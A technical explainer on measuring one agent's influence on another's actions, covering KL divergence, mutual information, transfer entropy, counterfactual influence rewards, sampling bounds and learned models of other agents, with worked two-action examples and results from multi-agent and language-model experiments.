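# Estimating One Agent's Influence on Another from Limited Data and Learned Models

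## What is being estimated when we measure one agent's influence on another?

When agents share an environment, what one does often changes what the others do next. For example, a driver brakes and the car behind slows down, or a trading program sells and a rival program changes its prices. Researchers call this dependence influence and measure it by how much one agent's action changes the probability distribution of another agent's later action.

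Estimates of influence have several uses. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave game-playing agents an extra reward for influencing one another, expecting this to encourage coordination. An auditor might use an estimate to find out from logs whether one program is steering another. Neuroscientists ask the same question about brain areas, and their methods also apply to other agents. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, use "agent" for any interacting part of a system, including a neuron, and their formulas require only the probabilities of what each part does.

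The definition of influence is exact, but it depends on those probabilities, and an observer usually has to estimate them from a limited record of what the agents did.

### Policies, trajectories and a two-action example

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation, including situations that never come up. The situation includes what the agent currently observes and the contents of its memory, if it has one. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, observations and actions in one run, with only one action per agent at each step. Influence is hard to estimate mostly because we want to know the agents' policies but have only trajectories.

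To see how the measures work, suppose we want to know how much agent A influences agent B. A goes left or right with equal probability. B sees which way A went, then goes the same way with probability 0.8 and the opposite way with probability 0.2.

### From KL divergence to transfer entropy

Start with B's behaviour when nobody knows what A did. B then goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Jaques and colleagues call this average the marginal policy of B, and they measure influence by how far B's policy, given A's actual action, lies from it. The usual yardstick for that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over B's actions $b$ it is

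$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_b p(b)\,\ln\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over actions drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under $p$ to its probability under $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, explains it as the extra message length that results from designing a code for $q$ when the data follow $p$.

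If A goes left, $p$ is (0.8, 0.2) and $q$ is (0.5, 0.5), and the sum has two terms:

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.278 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping $p$ and $q$ here would give 0.223 nats.

That is the influence of one particular action. Averaging over A's actions, each weighted by how often A takes it, gives the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

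$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = \sum_a p(a)\, D\big(p(b \mid a)\,\|\,p(b)\big).$$

This quantity measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's, on average. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so both actions have a divergence of 0.193 nats. Their average, the true influence of A on B, is therefore also 0.193 nats.

We get the same answer from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, $H(B) = -\sum_b p(b)\ln p(b)$. Before we learn A's action, B's entropy is that of a fair coin, 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is that of a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, 0.500 nats. The difference is 0.193 nats.

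If B copies A with probability 0.5, its policy is (0.5, 0.5) whatever A does. Both ratios in the sum are then 1, so both logarithms are zero and the influence is zero. For copying probabilities between 0.5 and 1, the influence is as follows.

| Probability that B copies A | True influence (nats) | True influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.119 |
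| 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.531 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 1 |

The influence score is far from linear in how often one agent copies another. An agent that copies 60% of the time is visibly following someone, yet the score is only about 3% of the maximum. The score also has no sign, so it would still be 0.193 nats if B did the opposite of A 80% of the time.

Mutual information depends on how both agents currently behave, so it can change when A's policy changes even if B's does not. If B's policy stays the same but A now goes left 90% of the time, the mutual information drops to 0.073 nats, because A's action is easier to guess and seeing it provides less information. A's usual move to the left now scores about 0.01 nats, and its rare move to the right scores about 0.64.

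Mutual information has another property that limits its use here. As Schreiber points out, it is symmetric: exchanging A and B leaves the value unchanged, so the formula by itself gives no direction. It can also be high when neither agent affects the other. Two drivers who stop at the same red light behave alike, although each would have stopped without the other. The remedy is to compare them only across moments when the light shows the same colour, which leads to conditional mutual information. For a third variable $C$ it is

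$$I(A;B \mid C) = \sum_{a,b,c} p(a,b,c)\,\ln\frac{p(b \mid a,c)}{p(b \mid c)}.$$

This quantity is how much knowing A's action reduces uncertainty about B's action when $C$ is already known. If two drivers respond only to the traffic light and $C$ is the light's colour, the value is zero.

Transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced, applies this idea to agents acting over time. The thing already known is the second agent's own past:

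$$T_{A \to B} = I\big(B_{t+1};\, A_t^{(l)} \,\big|\, B_t^{(k)}\big) = \sum p\big(b_{t+1}, b_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\big)\,\ln\frac{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(b_{t+1} \mid b_t^{(k)}\big)}.$$

Here $A_t^{(l)}$ stands for A's last $l$ actions up to time $t$, and $B_t^{(k)}$ for B's last $k$. Transfer entropy measures how much A's past improves the prediction of B's next action beyond what B's own past provides. Despite its name, it is a conditional mutual information and not strictly an entropy, as the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes.

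We can apply transfer entropy to the two agents by having them play repeated rounds. A chooses its action by a new coin toss each round, and B copies A's previous action with probability 0.8. B's own past carries no information about its next move, so the transfer entropy from A to B is again 0.193 nats. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero because B's actions don't affect A's coin toss, so transfer entropy, unlike mutual information, depends on direction.

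Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a recording of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions. He added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

Conditioning on B's past removes what B would have done anyway, but it also brings in information that A's and B's pasts provide only in combination. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, take a case where A moves at random and B goes right if A's last move and its own last move were different, and left if they matched. Neither last move alone helps predict B's next move, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from A to B is one bit. However, someone who already knew A's moves could attribute that same bit to B's past.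 James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two histories jointly and that it is wrong to say it flowed from A. They also describe a reverse case, in which A and B both move at random and a third agent responds to whether their last moves differed. The transfer entropy from A to the third agent is then zero, even though A's move affects the response every time.

Transfer entropy measures the predictive information gained from knowing the source's state. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes this from causal effect, which concerns what happens when someone changes the source. The two agree only under further assumptions. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists one of these for transfer entropy, that no unrecorded common cause drives both series. The copying example meets this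 condition because only a coin toss determines what A does.

### The quantity and its estimator

Every number so far was calculated from known probabilities. When those probabilities are unknown, the true influence is still 0.193 nats, but it has to be estimated from data, and the procedure for doing this is called an estimator. People tend to use one name for both the quantity and its estimate, so a published "transfer entropy" may be the quantity itself or the value that one program returned for one file. Lizier (2014), in *JIDT*, describes a software toolkit in which the user first chooses a measure and then chooses among several estimators of it. Different estimators can return different values for the same data.

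An estimate $\hat I$ of the true influence $I$ can be wrong because of bias or variance, both defined over many repetitions of the data collection. Bias is the average error, $\mathrm{E}(\hat I) - I$. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, $\mathrm{E}\big((\hat I - \mathrm{E}\,\hat I)^2\big)$, and its square root is the standard deviation.

Suppose an analyst knows everything about the example except how often B copies. She watches ten rounds and uses the observed rate as if it were the true one. If she sees seven copies, she reports 0.082 nats, and if she sees nine, she reports 0.368. Eight copies would give the right answer, but that happens in only about 30% of such records. Over many records her estimates average 0.250 nats, which is 0.057 too high, and their standard deviation is 0.195, about as large as the influence she is trying to measure.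 Averaging over a hundred separate ten-round records would remove most of the variance but none of the bias, because the bias comes from the length of each record.

### Three levels of access

The available estimators depend mainly on whether the analyst has access to the other agent's policy, its ongoing behaviour, or only a finished record.

Someone with access to B's policy can query it directly. Such access is common when one team trains all the agents in a simulation and can run their networks on any input. The analyst feeds B the situation with "A went left", reads off the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then feeds it the same situation with "A went right". She can also test any counterfactual action, meaning one that A could have taken in that situation but did not. She doesn't need to estimate B's response at that moment from samples.

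She must hold everything else fixed. Jaques and colleagues, who computed their influence reward this way in their first experiment, point out that "everything else" includes B's internal memory as well as B's current view of the environment. Otherwise the effects of earlier steps could get mixed up with the effect of A's present action.

More often, others don't have access to B's policy, perhaps because B belongs to someone else, and can only observe what B does. They can still fit a model that predicts B's actions from the situation and A's actions, then query the model instead of B. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent such a network, called a model of other agents (MOA). A can vary its actions from one round to the next, and even randomise them on purpose, which makes its experience something like an experiment. It can also enter any action into the model. But at any given moment A takes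 only one action and sees one response. The model has to predict how B would have responded to a different action, so the influence estimate can be no more accurate than the model.

An analyst working from a finished record, such as a log file from a system that has since shut down, cannot change what A did and can only compare occasions on which A happened to act differently, assuming that they were otherwise alike. If A always went left in some situation, the record contains no evidence of how B would have responded had A gone right. Lizier and Prokopenko illustrate this with a short circuit that starts a fire only when something flammable is nearby. Transfer entropy does not detect this link unless the record includes a short circuit near something flammable with no other source of fire present.

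Estimating influence from a record also requires an assumption about time. Wibral and colleagues explain that one can estimate a probability only from repetitions, and a single run seldom repeats itself exactly. The usual solution is to assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the probabilities are the same at every step, and to pool all the steps. An agent that is still learning violates this assumption because its policy changes during the record.

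An analyst can still learn a good deal from a record if it is rich enough and the analyst knows what else to condition on. Lizier and Prokopenko compared measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule from its own state and its two neighbours' states. Transfer entropy was 0.521 bits when it was conditioned on exactly the right other cells and one step of history. A measure of causal effect, defined by what would happen if someone set the cells' states by hand, was 0.523 bits. With sixteen steps of history, the transfer entropy fell to well under half of its earlier value, because a cell's own long past already predicted most of what its neighbour would otherwise have added. An analyst with only the record has to choose the history length and find the right set of other causes.

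## What can be computed when the other agent's policy can be queried?

If A has only a few possible actions, an analyst who can query B's policy can try them all and compute the influence in a given situation exactly. If A's action is a written message, she can try only a sample of the possible messages. Her estimate is then too high or too low on average, depending on whether she includes the message A actually sent in the sample.

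### The counterfactual influence reward

To compute their influence reward in a situation $z$, which includes what B observes and what B has in memory, Jaques and colleagues run B's policy on every action $\tilde a$ that A could take. They weight the results by A's own policy to get B's marginal policy. The score for the action $a$ that A took is the KL divergence of B's policy given $a$ from that average:

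$$c(a,z) = D\Big(p(b\mid a,z)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a} p(\tilde a\mid z)\,p(b\mid \tilde a,z)\Big).$$

If there are several other agents, A's score is the sum of its influence on each. During training, A's total reward is a weighted sum of this score and the game's reward.

For example, suppose A goes left, goes right or waits with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. B goes left with probability 0.8 if A went left, 0.2 if A went right and 0.5 if A waited. B's marginal probability of going left is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Going left or right therefore scores 0.193 nats, as in the two-action example. Waiting scores zero because B's response to it happens to match B's average behaviour, even though B may well have noticed that A waited.

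Weighting these scores by how often A takes each action gives the mutual information, as before, but now within one situation:

$$\sum_a p(a\mid z)\,c(a,z) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b\mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{p(b\mid z)} = I(A;B\mid Z=z).$$

Averaging over the situations that come up gives the conditional mutual information $I(A;B \mid Z)$. In the three-action example it is 0.096 nats, since half of A's actions score 0.193 and the other half score zero. A draws its actions from its own policy during play, so its average reward over many runs estimates the same quantity. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless reward A for each action separately, because this helps A learn which actions are influential. They add that whether training maximises the mutual information depends on how the learning goes.

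A version that was also tried scores only the action $b$ that B took, as $\ln\,[p(b\mid a,z)/p(b\mid z)]$. This score has the same average as the KL divergence but is noisier. When B copies A with probability 0.8, the score is 0.470 nats if B copies and −0.916 if it doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of 0.555 around an average of 0.193. The KL divergence is 0.193 every time, so someone who can read B's probabilities has no reason to use the noisier score.

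### What has to stay fixed

Leaving B's memory out of $z$ can make influence appear where there is none. Suppose B ignores A's current move and copies A's previous move, which it remembers, with probability 0.8, and A repeats its previous move 90% of the time. An analyst who fixed B's view of the environment but let its memory vary would find B matching A's current move with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and would report 0.120 nats of influence. If she also fixed B's memory, B's probabilities would be the same whatever A did now, and she would correctly report zero.

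The agents in these experiments use a recurrent network called an LSTM, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, so every query about a given moment has to start from a copy of B's internal state at that moment. Holding B's view and memory fixed gives the effect of A's action in the one situation that arose. Jaques and colleagues contrast this with the usual causal question of what A's action does on average across situations. They don't have to guess at hidden variables because they built all the networks and could store every input.

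The order of moves also matters. If B's policy takes A's action from the same step as an input, A has to choose first. If A's policy also needed B's action from that step, neither agent could move. Jaques and colleagues therefore let influence run in only one direction in their first experiment. They divided the agents into influencers, who act first, and influencees, who see the influencers' actions, with no agent in both groups.

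Measuring the effect on B's action one step later removes this restriction, so any agent can influence any other. However, A's action may have changed the environment by then, so the analyst has to work out what B would have seen if A had acted differently. This is easier when A influences B through a message. In the second experiment, A's message from the previous step is a separate input to B's network, so the analyst can change the message without changing B's other inputs.

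### When A has too many actions to try

When A has only a few possible actions, the analyst can run B on each one and compute A's influence in a given situation without sampling error. An average over situations still has sampling error, because she has visited only some of them. If A is a language model, its action may be a paragraph of text, and she can't run B on every possible paragraph. She can instead draw some messages from A's policy, run B on each, and average B's action distributions to estimate its marginal policy.

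Let $a_1$ be the action A really took and $b$ be B's response to it. The analyst draws further actions $a_2,\dots,a_m$ independently from A's policy in the same situation. She can then estimate the marginal probability of $b$ with or without the real action:

$$\hat p_{\text{out}}(b) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m} p(b\mid a_i), \qquad \hat p_{\text{in}}(b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(b\mid a_i).$$

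Either way, the estimated influence is the average of $\ln\,[p(b\mid a_1)/\hat p(b)]$.

Leaving the real action out looks like the natural choice, because for any given $b$ the average of $\hat p_{\text{out}}(b)$ over many draws is exactly $p(b)$. The trouble comes from the logarithm. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function, such as the logarithm, the average of the function is at most the function of the average:

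$$\mathrm{E}\,\ln \hat p_{\text{out}}(b) \;\le\; \ln \mathrm{E}\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(b) = \ln p(b).$$

The influence estimate subtracts this logarithm, so it is too high when the logarithm is too low. On average, it is too high by $\mathrm{E}\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{out}})$, the expected KL divergence between B's true marginal policy and the sampled one.

Including the real action $a_1$ has the opposite effect. B chose $b$ in response to $a_1$, so $a_1$ tends to make $b$ more likely than A's other actions would, and including it inflates the denominator for $b$.

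To see that the estimate is always too low on average, note that all $m$ actions came from the same policy, so any one of them could equally well have been the real one. If we know the set of actions but not which of them A took, the distribution of B's response is $\hat p_{\text{in}}$ itself. The average shortfall is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}\,\sum_b \hat p_{\text{in}}(b)\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{\text{in}}(b)}{p(b)} = \mathrm{E}\,D(\hat p_{\text{in}}\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; 0.$$

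The inequality is Jensen's again, this time for the convex function $x\ln x$.

The inclusive estimate also can't exceed $\ln m$. Its denominator contains the term $p(b\mid a_1)/m$ and the other terms can't be negative, so the ratio is at most $m$.

The true influence thus lies between the two expected values. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive this pair of bounds, which differ only in whether the denominator includes the real sample. The same calculation is used in planning experiments, to estimate how much an outcome will reveal about an unknown quantity. The unknown quantity corresponds to A's action and the outcome to B's response. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, proved that the lower bound never falls as the number of samples grows and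 that it converges to the true value.

We can check the bounds on the two-action example, where A tosses a fair coin, B copies it with probability 0.8 and the true influence is 0.193 nats. With $m = 2$ there is one extra action. Half the time it matches the real one, and both estimates are zero. Otherwise the inclusive average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives 0.193, while the average without the real action is (0.2, 0.8), which gives 0.832. The expected estimates are therefore 0.096 with the real action included and 0.416 without it. The table gives the expected values for larger samples.

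| Actions $m$, real one included | Expected estimate, real action in (nats) | Expected estimate, real action out (nats) | Ceiling $\ln m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.264 | 1.386 |
| 8 | 0.170 | 0.221 | 2.079 |
| 32 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 3.466 |

A few dozen actions are plenty here. The lower and upper bounds are averages over many repetitions, so a single pair of estimates can miss the true value, and both estimates need error bars. With enough repetitions, the gap between the bounds shows how much error the sampled marginal could be causing. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a system on the lower bound, then computes the upper bound to check that the lower one is tight.

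Strong influence is much harder to estimate. Suppose A sends one of 1,000 equally likely messages and B repeats it correctly 99% of the time, otherwise picking one of the other 999 at random. The true influence is 6.78 nats. With $m = 20$, the inclusive estimate averages 2.95 nats, just under its ceiling of 3.00, and the ceiling would not reach the true value until $m$ was about 880. The estimate without the real message averages about 11.2 nats, because B's actual response is usually extremely unlikely under the 19 other messages. If B never made mistakes, the sampled average would usually be zero, making this second estimate infinite. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, advises caution with such bounds when the information is high or the sample is small.

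Sampling more useful actions can improve the estimate more than sampling a larger number of them. Foster and colleagues train a network to predict which values of the unknown quantity could have produced the observed outcome, sample from those values, and reweight the terms to correct for the change. In the example above, this would mean mostly sampling the message that would explain what B repeated. If the predictions match the exact probabilities, the estimate has no bias at any sample size. However, the method requires training another network.

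The ceiling has already appeared in measurements on language models. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs in which one model summarises a document and another answers questions from the summary. It measures how much information the summary carries about the document, so the document corresponds to A's action and the summary to B's response.

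He and colleagues averaged over 20 documents, including the real one, so their estimate cannot exceed 3.00 nats. On patient records, the estimates for two model families levelled off at the largest sizes, and on financial reports they levelled off at 3 billion parameters. Larger models may have conveyed more, but an estimate at its ceiling could not rise further. The paper calls the estimator unbiased, but including the real document makes it too low on average.

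They also took the probabilities from a different model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because the smallest summarisers sometimes gave high probability to nonsense. Poole and colleagues show that the inclusive estimate is still a lower bound whatever function scores the responses, provided the responses actually come from B. The upper bound requires B's true probabilities.

### Replacing a message and continuing the run

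These methods measure how A's message changes the next agent's reply. In a larger team, a message may matter because it affects what a third or fourth agent does much later. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) account for these later effects by resetting a team of language-model agents to the moment before a message, replacing that message with a different one and letting the rest of the team finish.

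This works only if the reset restores everything that matters. Let $\tau$ be the recorded trace up to that moment, $S$ the complete state of the system, $Y$ all later messages and $R$ the final reward. The condition is that for every message $a$ under test,

$$P\big(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), \tau\big) = P\big(Y, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), S\big),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone inserts the message by hand. In words, knowing the full state would tell us nothing further about what happens next. It is the same requirement as fixing B's memory, extended to the whole team.

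Chen and colleagues sort systems into three cases:

- **Recorded:** the trace contains every relevant variable, and the reset restores it. The condition holds.
- **Resampled:** some component is random, and the rerun draws it afresh from the right distribution. The estimates remain unbiased but become noisier.
- **Hidden state:** something affects the outcome that the team neither recorded nor resampled. There is no guarantee.

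Chen and colleagues put any system in the hidden-state case unless someone can show that it belongs in one of the others. Their own teams are recorded by construction, because a fixed template assembles each agent's input from the task and earlier messages. A team with tools would have to log the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every call, as well as its persistent memory and its decisions about which agent acts next. Even with a complete log, restoring the text of the conversation doesn't unsend an email or reverse an edit to a shared database. They also cite evidence that feeding a model its earlier text again can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation, although these differences roughly average out.

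The main test used two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems. One copy, the Reasoner, wrote four plans for each problem. The other, the Actor, wrote four solutions from each plan, and the test recorded how often the answer was right. A plan's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other plans. Leaving the plan's own result out of the comparison causes no bias here because credit is a simple difference, with no logarithm.

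They compared this with a critic, a network trained to predict a plan's reward from its text. They trained the critic on 400 problems, then used both methods to rank the plans for 100 others. They checked both rankings against a separate set of 16 new continuations per plan, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with the 16-continuation reference |
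|---|---|
| Trained critic | 0.29 |
| Four continuations per plan | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 continuations per plan | 0.73 |

The reference is itself noisy, so the last row shows how closely two references agree with each other. Rankings from four continuations agreed with the reference almost as closely, at 0.70 compared with 0.76 on the 75 problems where all of these rankings were available. The critic needs no continuations once trained, but its rankings agreed with the reference much less, even with four times the training data. The averages leave out problems where a method or the reference scored all four plans the same, which mostly happens when the team always succeeds or always fails. These results come from one small critic on one kind of task, so the size of the gap may differ for other critics or tasks.

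Running the alternatives removes bias, but the estimate can still be too noisy to be useful. With $n$ plans and $c$ continuations of each, the noise in one plan's credit has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward for a given plan. Four plans with four continuations each give $\sigma^2/3$. The formula doesn't depend on the number of agents, and measured noise stayed within about 10% of the prediction for teams making 2 to 10 decisions.

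However, the differences between messages shrank in the longest chains. Chen and colleagues split the four continuations into two pairs and used each pair to rank the opening messages. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent team but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, whose first agent merely restates the problem.

Another test, which appears to need less computation, is to delete the message and see what changes. This measures the value of the agent writing anything at all rather than nothing. It shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, and more runs don't remove the shift. The influence reward instead compares A's action with what A might otherwise have done.

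All of this measures credit for reward, which is different from influence. If one plan leads the Actor to solve a problem by algebra and another by geometry, and both give the right answer, the choice of plan has had a large influence and earns no credit. Chen and colleagues therefore define influence separately in their appendix, as

$$I(J;Y\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the context the agent reads, $J$ says which of the sampled messages they inserted, and $Y$ is the text that follows.

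They also consider replacing $Y$ with just the final answer, or with just a right-or-wrong reward for that answer. Discarding detail can't add information, so the influence on the reward is at most the influence on the answer, which is at most the influence on the text. Because the reward has only two possible values, the influence on it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, however much the message changes what the other agents write.

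In a three-agent team, they estimated influence on the final answer at 150 decision points, using four alternative messages and four continuations of each. The average was 0.36 nats. Because $J$ covers only four messages, each value can be at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats. With exact answer probabilities, this would be the inclusive estimate with $m = 4$, which tends to be too low. But they estimated the probabilities by counting answers in 16 continuations, which tends to push the estimate up, and they applied a standard correction for that. Because the two errors have opposite signs, 0.36 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the influence of the agent's messages.

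## How does an agent estimate its influence from a learned model of the others?

When an agent queries a learned model instead of B's policy, the model's errors affect the influence estimate. If B ignores A, errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because the KL divergence is positive whether the model wrongly predicts that B follows A or that B avoids A. The agent can catch such errors by scoring the model's predictions against what B does next.

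### The model of other agents

Jaques and colleagues took this approach in their third experiment. Each agent has its own model of other agents (MOA), a network attached to the layer that processes the agent's view of the game. The MOA has its own fully connected layers and LSTM. It takes the agent's current view and everyone's latest actions as input, and outputs a probability for each action that each other agent could take at the next step.

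The MOA learns from the actions that the agent observes. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model $q$ gave to the action B really took:

$$L(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln q(b_{t+1}\mid a_t, v_t).$$

Here $v_t$ stands for the model's other inputs, which are A's view, B's latest action and the model's own memory. With plenty of data, the loss is lowest when $q$ equals B's true probabilities given those inputs.

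To compute its influence at a given step, A enters each action it could have taken into the MOA, keeps the other inputs fixed, and puts the predictions into the same formula as before. The agents don't have to share a network or a reward.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a good influence estimate. Suppose A tosses a fair coin and B copies it with probability 0.6. A model that ignores A has a loss of 0.693 nats, only 3% above the lowest achievable loss of 0.673, but it misses all of A's influence on B.

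Jaques and colleagues expected the MOA to be less accurate about agents that A can't see, so A receives the influence reward only when B is in its field of view. In the best settings they found, the MOA also trained only on visible agents. The reward excludes any influence A has on agents it can't see. Jaques and colleagues add that this restriction may encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people seek company too.

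### What the model has to learn

The MOA has to predict B's action one step later without access to B's view or memory. Jaques and colleagues point out that it must therefore learn how the environment changes after A acts, since this affects what B will see, and also learn something about B's internal memory. For example, if A steps in front of B, the model has to infer that A is now in the way and whether B was already heading there.

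They argue from a causal diagram that conditioning on A's own view is enough to rule out confounding. But a model can be free of confounding and still miss influence that depends on something A can't see. Suppose B copies A with probability 0.8 if B passed an apple earlier, and does the opposite with probability 0.8 if it didn't. The two cases are equally likely, and A can't tell them apart. The true influence is 0.193 nats in both. But averaged over what A can't see, B goes left half the time whatever A does, so even a perfect model based on A's information gives an influence of zero.

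In general, let $V$ be what A can see and remember, and $M$ be the rest of B's situation when A acts. If A's choice depends only on $V$ and chance, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(A;B\mid V,M) = I(A;B\mid V) + I(A;M\mid V,B).$$

Because the last term can't be negative, a perfect model restricted to A's information gives an average influence no higher than the value with B's memory held fixed. Errors in real models can raise the estimate.

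### Experiments I and III

Jaques and colleagues tested both kinds of estimate on the same two games, with five agents in each. Agents earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, so greedy picking exhausts the supply. The researchers computed influence from the other agents' real policies in Experiment I and from each agent's MOA in Experiment III. For each method, they searched at random for good settings, then ran the best ones with five random seeds. The baseline is A3C, a standard training algorithm, with no influence reward.

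| Method | Final group reward, Cleanup | Final group reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Experiment I: influence from real policies | 190 | 1073 |
| Experiment III: influence from the MOA | 392 | 588 |

Both influence methods beat the baseline in both games. The score with a learned model is about twice the score with the real policies in Cleanup, but only slightly more than half of it in Harvest. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so neither gap should be attributed to estimation error.

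In Experiment I, A influenced B within the same step. In the best settings, only one agent in Cleanup and three in Harvest received the reward for influencing others, and the best Cleanup setting also rewarded agents for being influenced. In Experiment III, any agent could influence any other agent it could see, one step later.

The experiments also used different formulas for influence. Experiment III used the KL divergence in both games. In Experiment I, the best settings used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for Cleanup and the score based on B's single actual action for Harvest.

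In a control version of Experiment III, agents that trained the MOA earned more than the A3C baseline even without the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues suggest that learning to predict others may improve the layer that the MOA shares with the agent's policy. They left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because an idle agent leaves more for the others and inflates the group's score.

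A direct test of the MOA would compare its influence estimates with the influence computed from B's real network, for the same agents at the same steps. In simulation, the experimenters could compute the real influence by copying the game, trying each of A's actions in the copy and running B's network on each result. Jaques and colleagues report the agents' rewards, but not how well the MOA predicted their actions. The nearest comparison is in *The Trace Is the State*, where ranking messages with a trained critic was much less accurate than ranking them with four real continuations, although those rankings concerned reward rather than influence.

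### How model error enters the estimate

A learned model can produce two different influence estimates. One is the model-implied influence, which the MOA reward uses. It puts the model's predictions into the influence formula as if they were B's true probabilities. The other is the held-out influence, which measures how much better the model predicts B's real actions when it knows what A did. It uses data on which the model has not trained:

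$$\hat I_{\text{held-out}} = \mathrm{E}\,\ln\frac{q(b\mid a,z)}{q(b\mid z)}.$$

The average is over what A and B really did in each situation $z$. To see how model error affects it, we can bring the true probabilities into the logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{q(b\mid a,z)}{q(b\mid z)} = \ln\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{p(b\mid z)} - \ln\frac{p(b\mid a,z)}{q(b\mid a,z)} + \ln\frac{p(b\mid z)}{q(b\mid z)}.$$

Each term on the right has a familiar average. The first gives the true influence and the other two give KL divergences:

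$$\hat I_{\text{held-out}} = I(A;B\mid Z) - \mathrm{E}\,D\big(p(b\mid a,z)\,\|\,q(b\mid a,z)\big) + \mathrm{E}\,D\big(p(b\mid z)\,\|\,q(b\mid z)\big).$$

Held-out influence is the true influence, minus the error of the predictor that sees A's action, plus the error of the predictor that doesn't. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) derives the same formula for language models, with the first half of a text in place of A's action and the second half in place of B's response. It also points out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the two errors enter the formula with opposite signs.

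Their work also shows how the predictor without A's action can be inaccurate. They needed the probability of the second half of a text on its own, but a language model treats its first input as the start of a document. The second half often began mid-sentence, so they had to correct the probabilities of its first two tokens. Otherwise, poor predictions for those tokens would have made the first half seem more informative than it was. Similarly, replacing A's action with a blank could make A seem more influential than it was if the MOA had never trained on blanks.

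An agent can avoid this problem by using one model for both predictions. It knows its own policy, so it can compute $q(b\mid z)$ by averaging $q(b\mid a,z)$ over its action probabilities. When two sets of distributions are averaged with the same weights, the KL divergence between the averages is at most the average KL divergence between the original pairs. The error in $q(b\mid z)$, which raises the estimate, is therefore never larger than the average error in $q(b\mid a,z)$, which lowers it. Held-out influence is then at most the true influence, apart from sampling noise.

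Model-implied influence has no such limit in either direction. The table shows both estimates when A tosses a fair coin, for several pairs of true and predicted copying probabilities.

| B copies A with probability | Model's prediction | True influence (nats) | Model-implied (nats) | Held-out (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.053 |
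| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.193 | −0.639 |

In the first row, B ignores A, but the model predicts that B goes left with probability 0.6 after A goes left and 0.4 after A goes right. The model-implied influence is 0.6 ln (0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln (0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats. B really goes each way half the time, so the held-out influence is 0.5 ln (0.6/0.5) + 0.5 ln (0.4/0.5) = −0.020 nats. True influence can't be negative, so a held-out value below zero means that using A's action made the predictions worse.

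In the second row, the model underestimates how often B copies A. Model-implied influence falls to less than half the true value, while held-out influence falls by only 0.026 nats, which is the KL divergence between B's true probabilities and the model's.

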